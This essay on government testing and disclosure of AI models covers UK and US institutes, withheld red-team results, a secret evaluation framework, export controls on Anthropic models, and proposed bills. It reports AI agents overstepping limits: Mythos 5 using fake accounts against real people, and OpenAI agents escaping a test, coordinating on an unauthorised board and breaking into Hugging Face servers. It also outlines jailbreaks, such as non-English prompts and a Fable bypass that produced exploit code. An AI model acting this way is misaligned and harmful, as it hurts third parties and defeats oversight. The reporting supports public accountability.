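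The institute has also published its own mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a real software developer. In ten of 122 runs, AI agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute admitted that it had given the agents open internet access without real-time monitoring for such behaviour. Before publishing, it warned the code-hosting site GitHub and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted. It planned an outside review by METR and followed up with *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which included a new evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios.

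This record is much better than the 2024 rules required. But a promise to publish a selection would also allow the institute to publish very little, and a future minister might prefer that, since the institute is part of a government department. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law. Such a law could require the institute to publish a report on every model it tests, by name and within a fixed time after the model's release, leaving out only the kinds of secret the law lists.

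## When the government withholds AI test results

American officials have kept AI test results, or the rules for producing them, from the public at least three times since late 2024. They never published a finished report on a red-team exercise. The White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on leading models. The government has also refused to disclose the framework it uses to examine models before their release. Documents or named witnesses confirm most of what happened. The reasons are harder to establish, because the government gave a detailed explanation only for withholding the framework, after a nonprofit sued.

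### The CAMLIS exercise

In October 2024, top scorers from NIST's ARIA pilot attacked products from four owners and judged NIST's list of generative AI risks. CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, hosted the exercise in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom organised the exercise, report that the owners' applications had to meet set criteria and that the testers worked in two teams.

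Most of what the public knows about the results comes from an August 2025 article in *Wired*, which The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises. The testers targeted Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco. They found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks.

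Without the report, readers cannot tell how many of the 139 methods were serious, or whether one trick that worked in four languages counted once or four times.

One participant confirmed in a post on a Williams College website, an unofficial publication, that the testers wrote a report on the weaknesses and that it never came out. The participant notes that this was in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions, but doesn't claim to know who decided to withhold the report.

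The political explanation comes from people *Wired* did not name. Several said that officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

A former NIST employee told *Wired* that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on tobacco and climate change. If that is right, the trouble began before Trump took office, and his appointees may never have had to order a report withheld. Officials who expected their new superiors to dislike a report could have decided on their own not to publish it.

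NIST's later behaviour fits the political explanation but does not prove it. The agency published its report on the larger ARIA pilot in November 2025, so the new administration did not withhold everything the programme produced. But that pilot dealt with recipes, travel plans and film spoilers, while the CAMLIS testers worked from a list that included misinformation, which Trump's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove from its risk framework.

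A year later, the organisers were still careful about what they disclosed. Kennedy and colleagues named NIST as their partner in the ARIA pilot, but for the CAMLIS exercise they mentioned only an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". They called the results "scientifically significant" and planned to discuss them in a conference talk, but their printed paper contains none of them. It thanks colleagues at NIST and partners who chose to remain anonymous. A government body apparently did not want its name on an exercise held at a conference with company representatives in the room.

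Those companies probably learned about their own weaknesses during the tests, but other people lost more when the results were withheld. Anyone can download Llama and run it, so Meta cannot repair the copies already in use, and the businesses running them had no warning about the four languages. If the results had been published, developers of similar products could also have tried the same attacks on their own systems.

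The testers' opinion of NIST's list also went unpublished. They reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. Publishing that criticism would have helped companies that rely on the list without helping attackers. But it was a finding about the government's own work, so the government had an interest in the result as well as in the test. A sponsor in this position could have published the comments on the list at once and shared the working attacks only with the four owners.

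### The reported order to CAISI

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

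The sources attributed the pause to growing fear that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the *Journal* called the order a victory for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The security fears and the dispute could both have contributed to the pause.

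Nobody has published the order. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, telling the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The best corroboration is that the centre was still not publishing its research in November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

CAISI's work on the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 still appeared after the pause began. The centre had little public work on American models, so the order stopped fewer reports than one would expect from the headlines. Its main effect was to make CAISI less likely ever to publish comparable reports on American models.

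Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold some details. If CAISI had found a way round Mythos's safeguards, publishing it before Anthropic could respond would have been reckless. But Anthropic had already announced in April that Mythos was good at finding weak points in computer defences, so attackers would have learned little more from a government score on a standard hacking test.

The length of the pause is harder to defend. Officials reportedly tied it to the implementation of the executive order, and on 3 August a White House official said the testing framework was finished. Three months later the centre still wasn't publishing. Because implementation can take years, the pause has no definite end. With a fixed end date, someone would have had to give a reason to extend it.

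Members of both parties raised objections. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), written on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, so his request left room for both secret and public testing.

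In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators asked six senior officials what public standards the administration used to decide that a model was dangerous, what part CAISI played, and whether independent experts could help with the benchmarking. The letter, written on 3 August, did not mention the pause. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

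The senators had recently seen the government restrict AI models, citing a security concern it did not disclose. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the senators, the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later.

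Officials may have been right to act, but outsiders could not check whether the jailbreak gave users anything dangerous or whether competing models had the same weakness. The government could have answered both questions in general terms without publishing the jailbreak prompt. The senators asked how the government would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and testers and developers both need a rule for making that distinction.

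### The framework nobody can read

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under its section on the most capable models, the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. These tests have a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define publicly. The process then works roughly as follows:

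1. A developer that has chosen to take part asks the government whether its new model is covered.
2. The NSA's director makes the decision, using the classified tests.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company.
4. Selected "trusted partners", such as operators of important infrastructure, receive the model next so that they can strengthen their defences before its wider release.

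The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the tests as a process companies may use to assess their models. But Budd points out in a letter that the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. So a company might give the government its unreleased model and learn little about the result.

The order classified the tests but not the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies take part. The White House kept both from the public. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official who announced the framework's completion did not immediately explain how the government would report results. In the same announcement, the official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to an Axios story quoted in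 Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

The companies knew more than the public did. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials to discuss the framework. The White House announced no agreements afterwards.

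Supporters of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The second argument is weak because the White House had just announced that the document was complete. Governments also routinely publish drafts, as NIST does with its testing guidance.

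The White House framework for testing AI models was still not public in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. That month, 28 organisations asked Trump to release it in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage.

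### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

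The science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out, and that he learned little except that two senior science officials had been involved.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal after seeing the letter. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examined the accompanying index, which Protect Democracy had posted online. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages.

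| Record withheld in full | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; protection under another law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; protection under another law; confidential business information |

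The government's case for withholding is strongest for the messages about trusted partners. It argues that the names came from confidential customer lists. A list of organisations with a powerful hacking model would also help anyone who wanted to steal the model. The government's claim about the draft order is plausible too, since the law generally protects discussion that comes before a decision.

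The government's case for withholding the framework is much weaker. The national security exemption covers properly classified information, but in August an official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. That official may have spoken loosely, or somebody may have classified the document later. The exemption for internal deliberation also fits a finished policy poorly, especially one that the government has shared with companies, as Protect Democracy alleges. The other law the government cites, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, mainly protects threat information that companies give the government, so it is an odd basis for withholding rules that the government wrote.

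A court may still accept some of these arguments, because judges usually defer to officials on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by 6 November. Even a win for Protect Democracy could come too late to be much use. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so officials could apply the framework to several more of them before a court decides whether the public may read it.

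The index did show that the framework is seven pages long and that officials were clearing partners for early access throughout the summer. They had started by 25 June, more than a month before the framework was ready.

### How much secrecy the tests need

A cyber benchmark needs more secrecy than most tests. Its tasks might include unpatched flaws in real software, and publishing those would help attackers and reveal what the NSA knows. Developers could also train their models on published tasks.

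It also makes sense to withhold the exact threshold. Developers who knew it could adjust a model, or the way it behaves in tests, to score just below it, as the factory auditors in Gujarat did with their readings. Detailed scores can be sensitive too, since criminals could learn from them which model is unusually good at, for example, breaking into hospital systems.

None of these arguments applies to the rules of the process. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how a company can challenge a decision, who sees the results, or how long the government may take. Those rules matter a great deal to a developer planning a release or a bank that wants to know why its competitor has early access. Protect Democracy warns that secret criteria could hide favouritism. It has offered no evidence that officials have favoured anyone, but outsiders could not check without seeing the criteria.

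The greatest loss from withholding results is that outsiders cannot catch mistakes. Testers may set up a model badly or choose tasks that measure the wrong skill. Readers could question CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag because the centre had published its benchmarks and how it weighted them. Even the developer may be unable to check a classified test this way. A threshold set too low could delay harmless models, and one set too high could let a dangerous model through before hospitals and power companies have had time to prepare.

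Recent experience suggests that organisations can disclose a lot about dangerous behaviour. Protect Democracy's complaint describes how OpenAI models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They had studied about 1,300 transcripts and described how some 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 of them took part in the attack.

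The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was describing a past failure that it was working to prevent, while the NSA wants to reuse its tests. But independent researchers who study such failures don't know whether the government tests for them, so they may duplicate its work or leave gaps they assume it has covered. UK AISI is a closer comparison because it publishes cyber test results for named American models. The NSA may have better reasons for secrecy, since it can draw on more sensitive knowledge, but the British reports make it hard to argue that every official result about these models must stay secret.

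### Publishing part of a test

A government can publish its method and keep some or all of the tasks secret, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. The NSA could similarly state how many tasks it uses, what broad skills they cover, how many attempts each model gets and whether the model's safeguards are on. It could also explain how it turns the results into a score and how uncertain that score is. Computer scientists could then object to a bad method before it affected a release, though they still couldn't judge the quality of the secret tasks.

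Another possibility is a dated public summary, much like the unclassified version of the Pentagon testing director's annual report. It could appear 30 days after an AI model's general release. It would name the model and version, give the length of the test, compare the model broadly with its predecessor and list the subjects left out.

Deadlines would have made a difference in all three American cases. The CAMLIS report had no due date, so it could go unpublished without anyone deciding to suppress it. CAISI's pause could continue because it had no deadline either. If Executive Order 14409 had set a publication date for the framework, Protect Democracy would have had a much simpler case to argue.

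A public summary can mislead if an official writes it, because the official can turn "the safeguards failed in most attempts" into "the test identified opportunities for improvement" without lying. The testers should therefore write it themselves, and someone with access to the classified report should confirm that the two agree.

### Outside assessors with security clearances

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists recommended that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors to do that kind of checking. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements but are not government agencies. The federation named MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and two centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

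The proposal targets the NSA's double role as standard-setter and judge. Under the plan, the centres would examine the evidence, but cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorises cloud services. NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

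These centres have advantages over a university or an ordinary company. They already have secure buildings, technical staff, and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

The federation admits that another assessor would take time and resources. It thinks the burden is manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department, but it does not say how many days an assessment would need, and the government has a model for no more than 30 days. If the centres had to examine every model before the NSA could decide, the NSA might have to shorten its own tests, or developers might lose patience with a voluntary programme. The centres could instead audit the benchmark before anyone uses it, and later check a sample of the NSA's decisions. That would catch errors in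 the benchmark without delaying each release, but the centres might not find a mistake about a particular model until it was on sale.

Independence from the government is a bigger problem. The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as a strength, and those relationships would help the work start quickly. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract, much as a testing laboratory worries about losing a vendor. The rules on outside work may also leave gaps. MITRE, which runs one of the proposed centres, reviewed Georgia's voting machines for their manufacturer without testing a device itself.

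Congress could strengthen the plan by paying the assessors from a separate budget and appointing them for fixed terms of several years. It could also give them the right to send a classified disagreement to the relevant committees and the NSA at the same time. Members of Congress would then learn of a disputed decision even if the public could not. Without this right, the NSA could ignore an assessor's objection and nobody outside the process would know.

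## Acting on the findings

An assessor's objection protects nobody until someone repairs the system, limits its use or openly accepts the risk. Getting from a finding to one of those results takes six steps, and each tends to fail in a recognisable way:

1. Confirm that the weakness is real. If this step fails, the tester and the owner are still arguing months later about whether the attack works.
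2. Rank it by the harm an attacker could do with it, alone or in combination with other weaknesses. A list on which nearly everything is "high" suggests that nobody has ranked anything.
3. Give it to a named person, with a date. Otherwise the agency may think the contractor is dealing with it while the contractor waits for instructions.
4. Fix it, or restrict the system until a fix is ready. One sign of trouble is a new paragraph in the user manual and no change to the system.
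5. Retest, using variations on the original attack and someone who did not make the repair. If the next team gets in the same way, either this step failed or nobody took it.
6. Report what is still open, why, and who accepted the risk. A count of repairs means little without a count of the findings that remain.

Testers can do the first and fifth steps and help with the second. The others need someone who controls money, staff and the system, so the sponsor should identify that person before the test starts.

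### Weapons with known weaknesses

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the weapon systems tested had weaknesses that could endanger a mission, and testers found most of these weaknesses with simple tools. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

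The owners already knew about some of these weaknesses. In one assessment, the testers found that the weapon's programme office had corrected only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had implemented it, and they blamed contractor error. In a different assessment, the testers exploited ten weaknesses that earlier teams had reported.

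The 1 in 20 figure comes from a single test report, so it is not a repair rate for the Pentagon as a whole. The tests also took place late in development, when programmes could still make repairs before troops received the weapon. But even for a single case, the officials' explanation is troubling, because they thought the problem was solved and apparently learned otherwise only when another team broke in. They would have found out much earlier from a short retest after the contractor's work.

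Some of the findings could not be fixed in software. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. On another system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Findings like these can easily go unaddressed, because an engineering office can resolve every software flaw on its list without anyone retraining the operators.

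In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) published a follow-up audit of what military organisations had done about weaknesses that red teams had reported. It advised the head of US Southern Command to rank every unrepaired weakness by risk, act immediately on the most dangerous and put any that had to wait into an approved plan with milestones. The advice suggests that the command was not already doing all of this. A federal database still listed four of the audit's recommendations as open in June 2026. An open recommendation may mean that officials have acted but have not yet satisfied the auditors, though that seems less likely after about six years.

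The wider backlog was also growing. DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity* counted 330 open cybersecurity recommendations in September 2019, and DoD OIG counted 459 in August 2020. Some dated from 2011. These totals cover much more than red-team findings. The increase does not prove that repairs had slowed, because auditors add new recommendations while the department closes old ones. In July 2020 the department had another 1,710 open information technology findings from its financial audits.

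A later audit, DoD OIG's *DODIG-2023-057* (2023), examined the remote-access software that staff used during the pandemic. It recommended that one of the department's internal IT providers set deadlines for fixing all weaknesses, which implies that some had none. The auditors have since closed that recommendation.

### Why websites were quicker

During Hack the Pentagon, by contrast, staff repaired public websites as the reports came in. The comparison is a little unfair, because many website flaws are minor and weapons are far more complicated. But the difference has several causes, and a sponsor can address most of them.

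Software flaws are harder to fix in weapons than on a website. A website's owner can repair one copy for every visitor, and a faulty change may take the page down for an hour. A faulty change to an aircraft or a missile could kill someone, and one component can affect many others. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons must return to particular places to receive new software.

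These are good reasons for delay, but attackers can exploit a flaw until it is fixed. GAO gave the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had access to a patch in March 2017 but had not applied it by mid-May, when attackers used the flaw to reach the personal data of more than 145 million people. When a repair must take months, the owner can usually take a temporary measure sooner, such as disconnecting a component from a network or watching its logs more closely. The retest should cover that measure too.

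Whether findings lead to repairs depends on money and responsibility as much as engineering. According to test officials, programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments until around 2014 because their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. Fixing a flaw in such a weapon was not needed to fulfil a contract or meet a target, so the repair had to compete with features that the programme was obliged to deliver. For its websites, by contrast, the Pentagon had a repair team on call before the first hacker logged in, and hundreds of outsiders knew what they had reported. Most weapon findings are secret, so nobody outside the department can ask what became of them.

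### Repairs by AI developers

The developer of a hosted AI model controls every copy, as with a website, so it can make repairs very quickly. OpenAI described one such repair in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025). CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its customer's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer and impersonated the customer on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

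OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI found a way past those protections, and its attack succeeded about half the time. Without that work, the company might have given two serious flaws the lowest priority. When testers only hand over a list of defects, the system's owner decides how to rank them and has a reason to rank them low.

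UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over a longer period and sent the company more than a dozen reports, which OpenAI said led to repairs. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published the same month, Anthropic reported that the two institutes had attacked several versions of the filters on its models. It patched some of the weaknesses they found, and redesigned the filters after one attack because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Anthropic gave no repair time comparable to OpenAI's.

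These accounts all come from the two companies, which chose which findings to describe and benefit from appearing responsive. They are good evidence that government testers found problems the companies had missed, but weaker evidence of how quickly the companies usually fix them. A testing institute could provide better evidence, without helping attackers, by publishing each year how many findings it sent each developer, how many it had retested and how many had stayed open for longer than 90 days.

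Repairs to AI safeguards also tend to become less effective as new attacks appear. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had withstood about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities). In February UK AISI developed a new method of attack on closed models. A retest in January would have provided little evidence about that method. Developers usually repair the filters around a model without changing its underlying abilities, so each new way past the filters exposes the same abilities again. The date of the latest retest therefore matters as much as the date of the repair.

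### Advice, certificates, contracts and orders

OpenAI and Anthropic made these repairs voluntarily. CAISI and UK AISI can advise developers but cannot give them orders, and the Pentagon's auditors are in much the same position with the commands they examine. Advice works well when a repair is cheap and the owner would be embarrassed to leave the flaw in place, but badly when the repair would delay a profitable release or nobody else knows about the finding.

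Certification is stronger, because the owner cannot sell or use the product without approval. An official can also attach conditions, as Bowen did in California. But when customers already depend on the product, withdrawing its certificate hurts them as well as the manufacturer, so officials look for a condition under which it can still be sold and used.

As a customer, a government can also write contracts that require the supplier to fix serious flaws found in testing within a set time, pay for the retest and lose part of its fee if the flaw remains. This needs no new law and would have suited the weapons programme whose repairs were forgotten. But a contract protects only the buyer's own systems, and the buyer can use its purchasing power for purposes unrelated to test findings. Earlier in 2026, the administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept its models out of military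 work by contractors. The dispute was about whether the Pentagon could use the models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and no test had found the models unsafe.

The power to block a release is the strongest of the four because it protects people who never bought the product. It also does the most damage when the finding is wrong or officials overrate the finding.

### The June 2026 export-control order

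In June 2026, the US government forced an AI developer to withdraw a commercial model for the first time, acting on a finding from a private company. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

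Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They used it to get Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a weakness. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

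It is unclear whether the government sponsored the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security. Either way, Amazon had mixed interests, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also had its own customers to protect.

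Anthropic and the White House disagree about what happened on 12 June. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a threat to national security. White House officials said they had spent hours asking for cooperation, and the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have spent hours on the phone with the company before setting a 90-minute deadline.

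The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, with civil and criminal penalties for violations, but did not specify the security concern. By ten o'clock, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Verification could show that the jailbreak worked, but officials also needed to know whether it gave attackers anything new. Anthropic argued that it did not. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. It also reported that all eight models Anthropic tried, including the company's own small Haiku 4.5, could write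 the same demonstration code.

The owner ran these tests on its own product, but other people could repeat them. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also judged the abilities in the Amazon report well short of the cutting edge. The government has published no evidence to the contrary. Its best argument is that Fable's safeguards limited the public's access to an unusually capable hacking model, so even a small flaw in them might have led to a larger one. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. That was a reason to investigate quickly, but it does not explain why the order had to come before the investigation.

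The finding may also have been only part of the reason for the order. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were angry that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. The administration was also still in dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract. Sacks denied that this had influenced the order, but a government with several grievances against a company needs to document its technical reasons especially well.

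### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although no law required developers to get such approval.

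Anthropic's fix was a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the filter blocked 99% of them, but about a 10% chance if it blocked 99.9%. Anthropic added that the few answers that got past the filter might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which hinders defenders.

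CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. A national decision partly depended on this testing, but CAISI has not published the results, so readers have only Anthropic's summary.

The government had therefore confirmed the finding and retested the repair, but it never publicly explained how it had ranked the risk. Anthropic has since proposed a ranking method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The method is sensible, and officials should adopt something like it.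 But the companies should not assign the scores, because the score for added ability would have favoured Anthropic in June.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export controls for models that customers use over the internet. The question remains unsettled because Anthropic complied and the order ended after 18 days. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that agency decisions ordinarily face, though a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional.

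Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called the affair "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 came soon after the order.

### The bills and the European law

By December 2026, Congress had several proposals for a more regular process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main bills, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None had become law. The table also includes the European Union's AI Act and the bill Anthropic circulated, as The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its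 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | What a bad result can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent auditors in the July version; the revision provides for evaluations under a new regulator | The government may block the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
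| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff's proposal | Evaluations under a new regulator | The developer gets no approval and cannot release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government may block the model |
| Anthropic's bill | Draft, with promised changes | Evaluators who need no licence | The government may ask a court to block the model |
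| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fines for refusal |

The FRONTIER Act changed substantially in a short time. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. They took it from a longer draft, which included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the July bill required large developers to undergo independent audits. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone, as do the other two main bills.

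*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would have let the government block models but overridden state AI laws. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company later said that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Overriding state laws would matter most if the federal regulator were weak, because no state could then step in.

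The choice between private and government testers depends partly on how many companies need testing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Competition could attract skilled people that a government cannot afford. But if developers choose the verifiers, the verifiers will also compete to please them, as Gujarat's auditors did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading laboratories, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

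The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Schiff favoured something similar in September, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Evaluators who work beside the engineers would see more than visitors do, but they might come to sympathise with the company, so a sponsor should rotate them. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and the models will have changed several times by then.

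The July version of the FRONTIER Act required developers to provide transparency reports, so they would be describing their own products. Schiff wanted the monitors to report risks and ensure transparency, but a monitor can report to a regulator without telling the public anything. The European law does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations, and it obliges officials to protect trade secrets. All three would be better with a duty to publish a dated summary of each evaluation.

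In the United States, a company can normally ask a court to overturn an agency's final decision, and a developer blocked under any of the three main bills could probably do so unless Congress wrote a different procedure. The bills differ in who has to wait for the court. Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays off the market while the developer argues its case. Under Anthropic's bill, the government has to wait, because it must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it can block anything. That would prevent another order like June's. But imminence is hard to prove with a test of what a model could do, since a tester can show that a model is able to help with a serious attack without knowing whether anyone is planning one.

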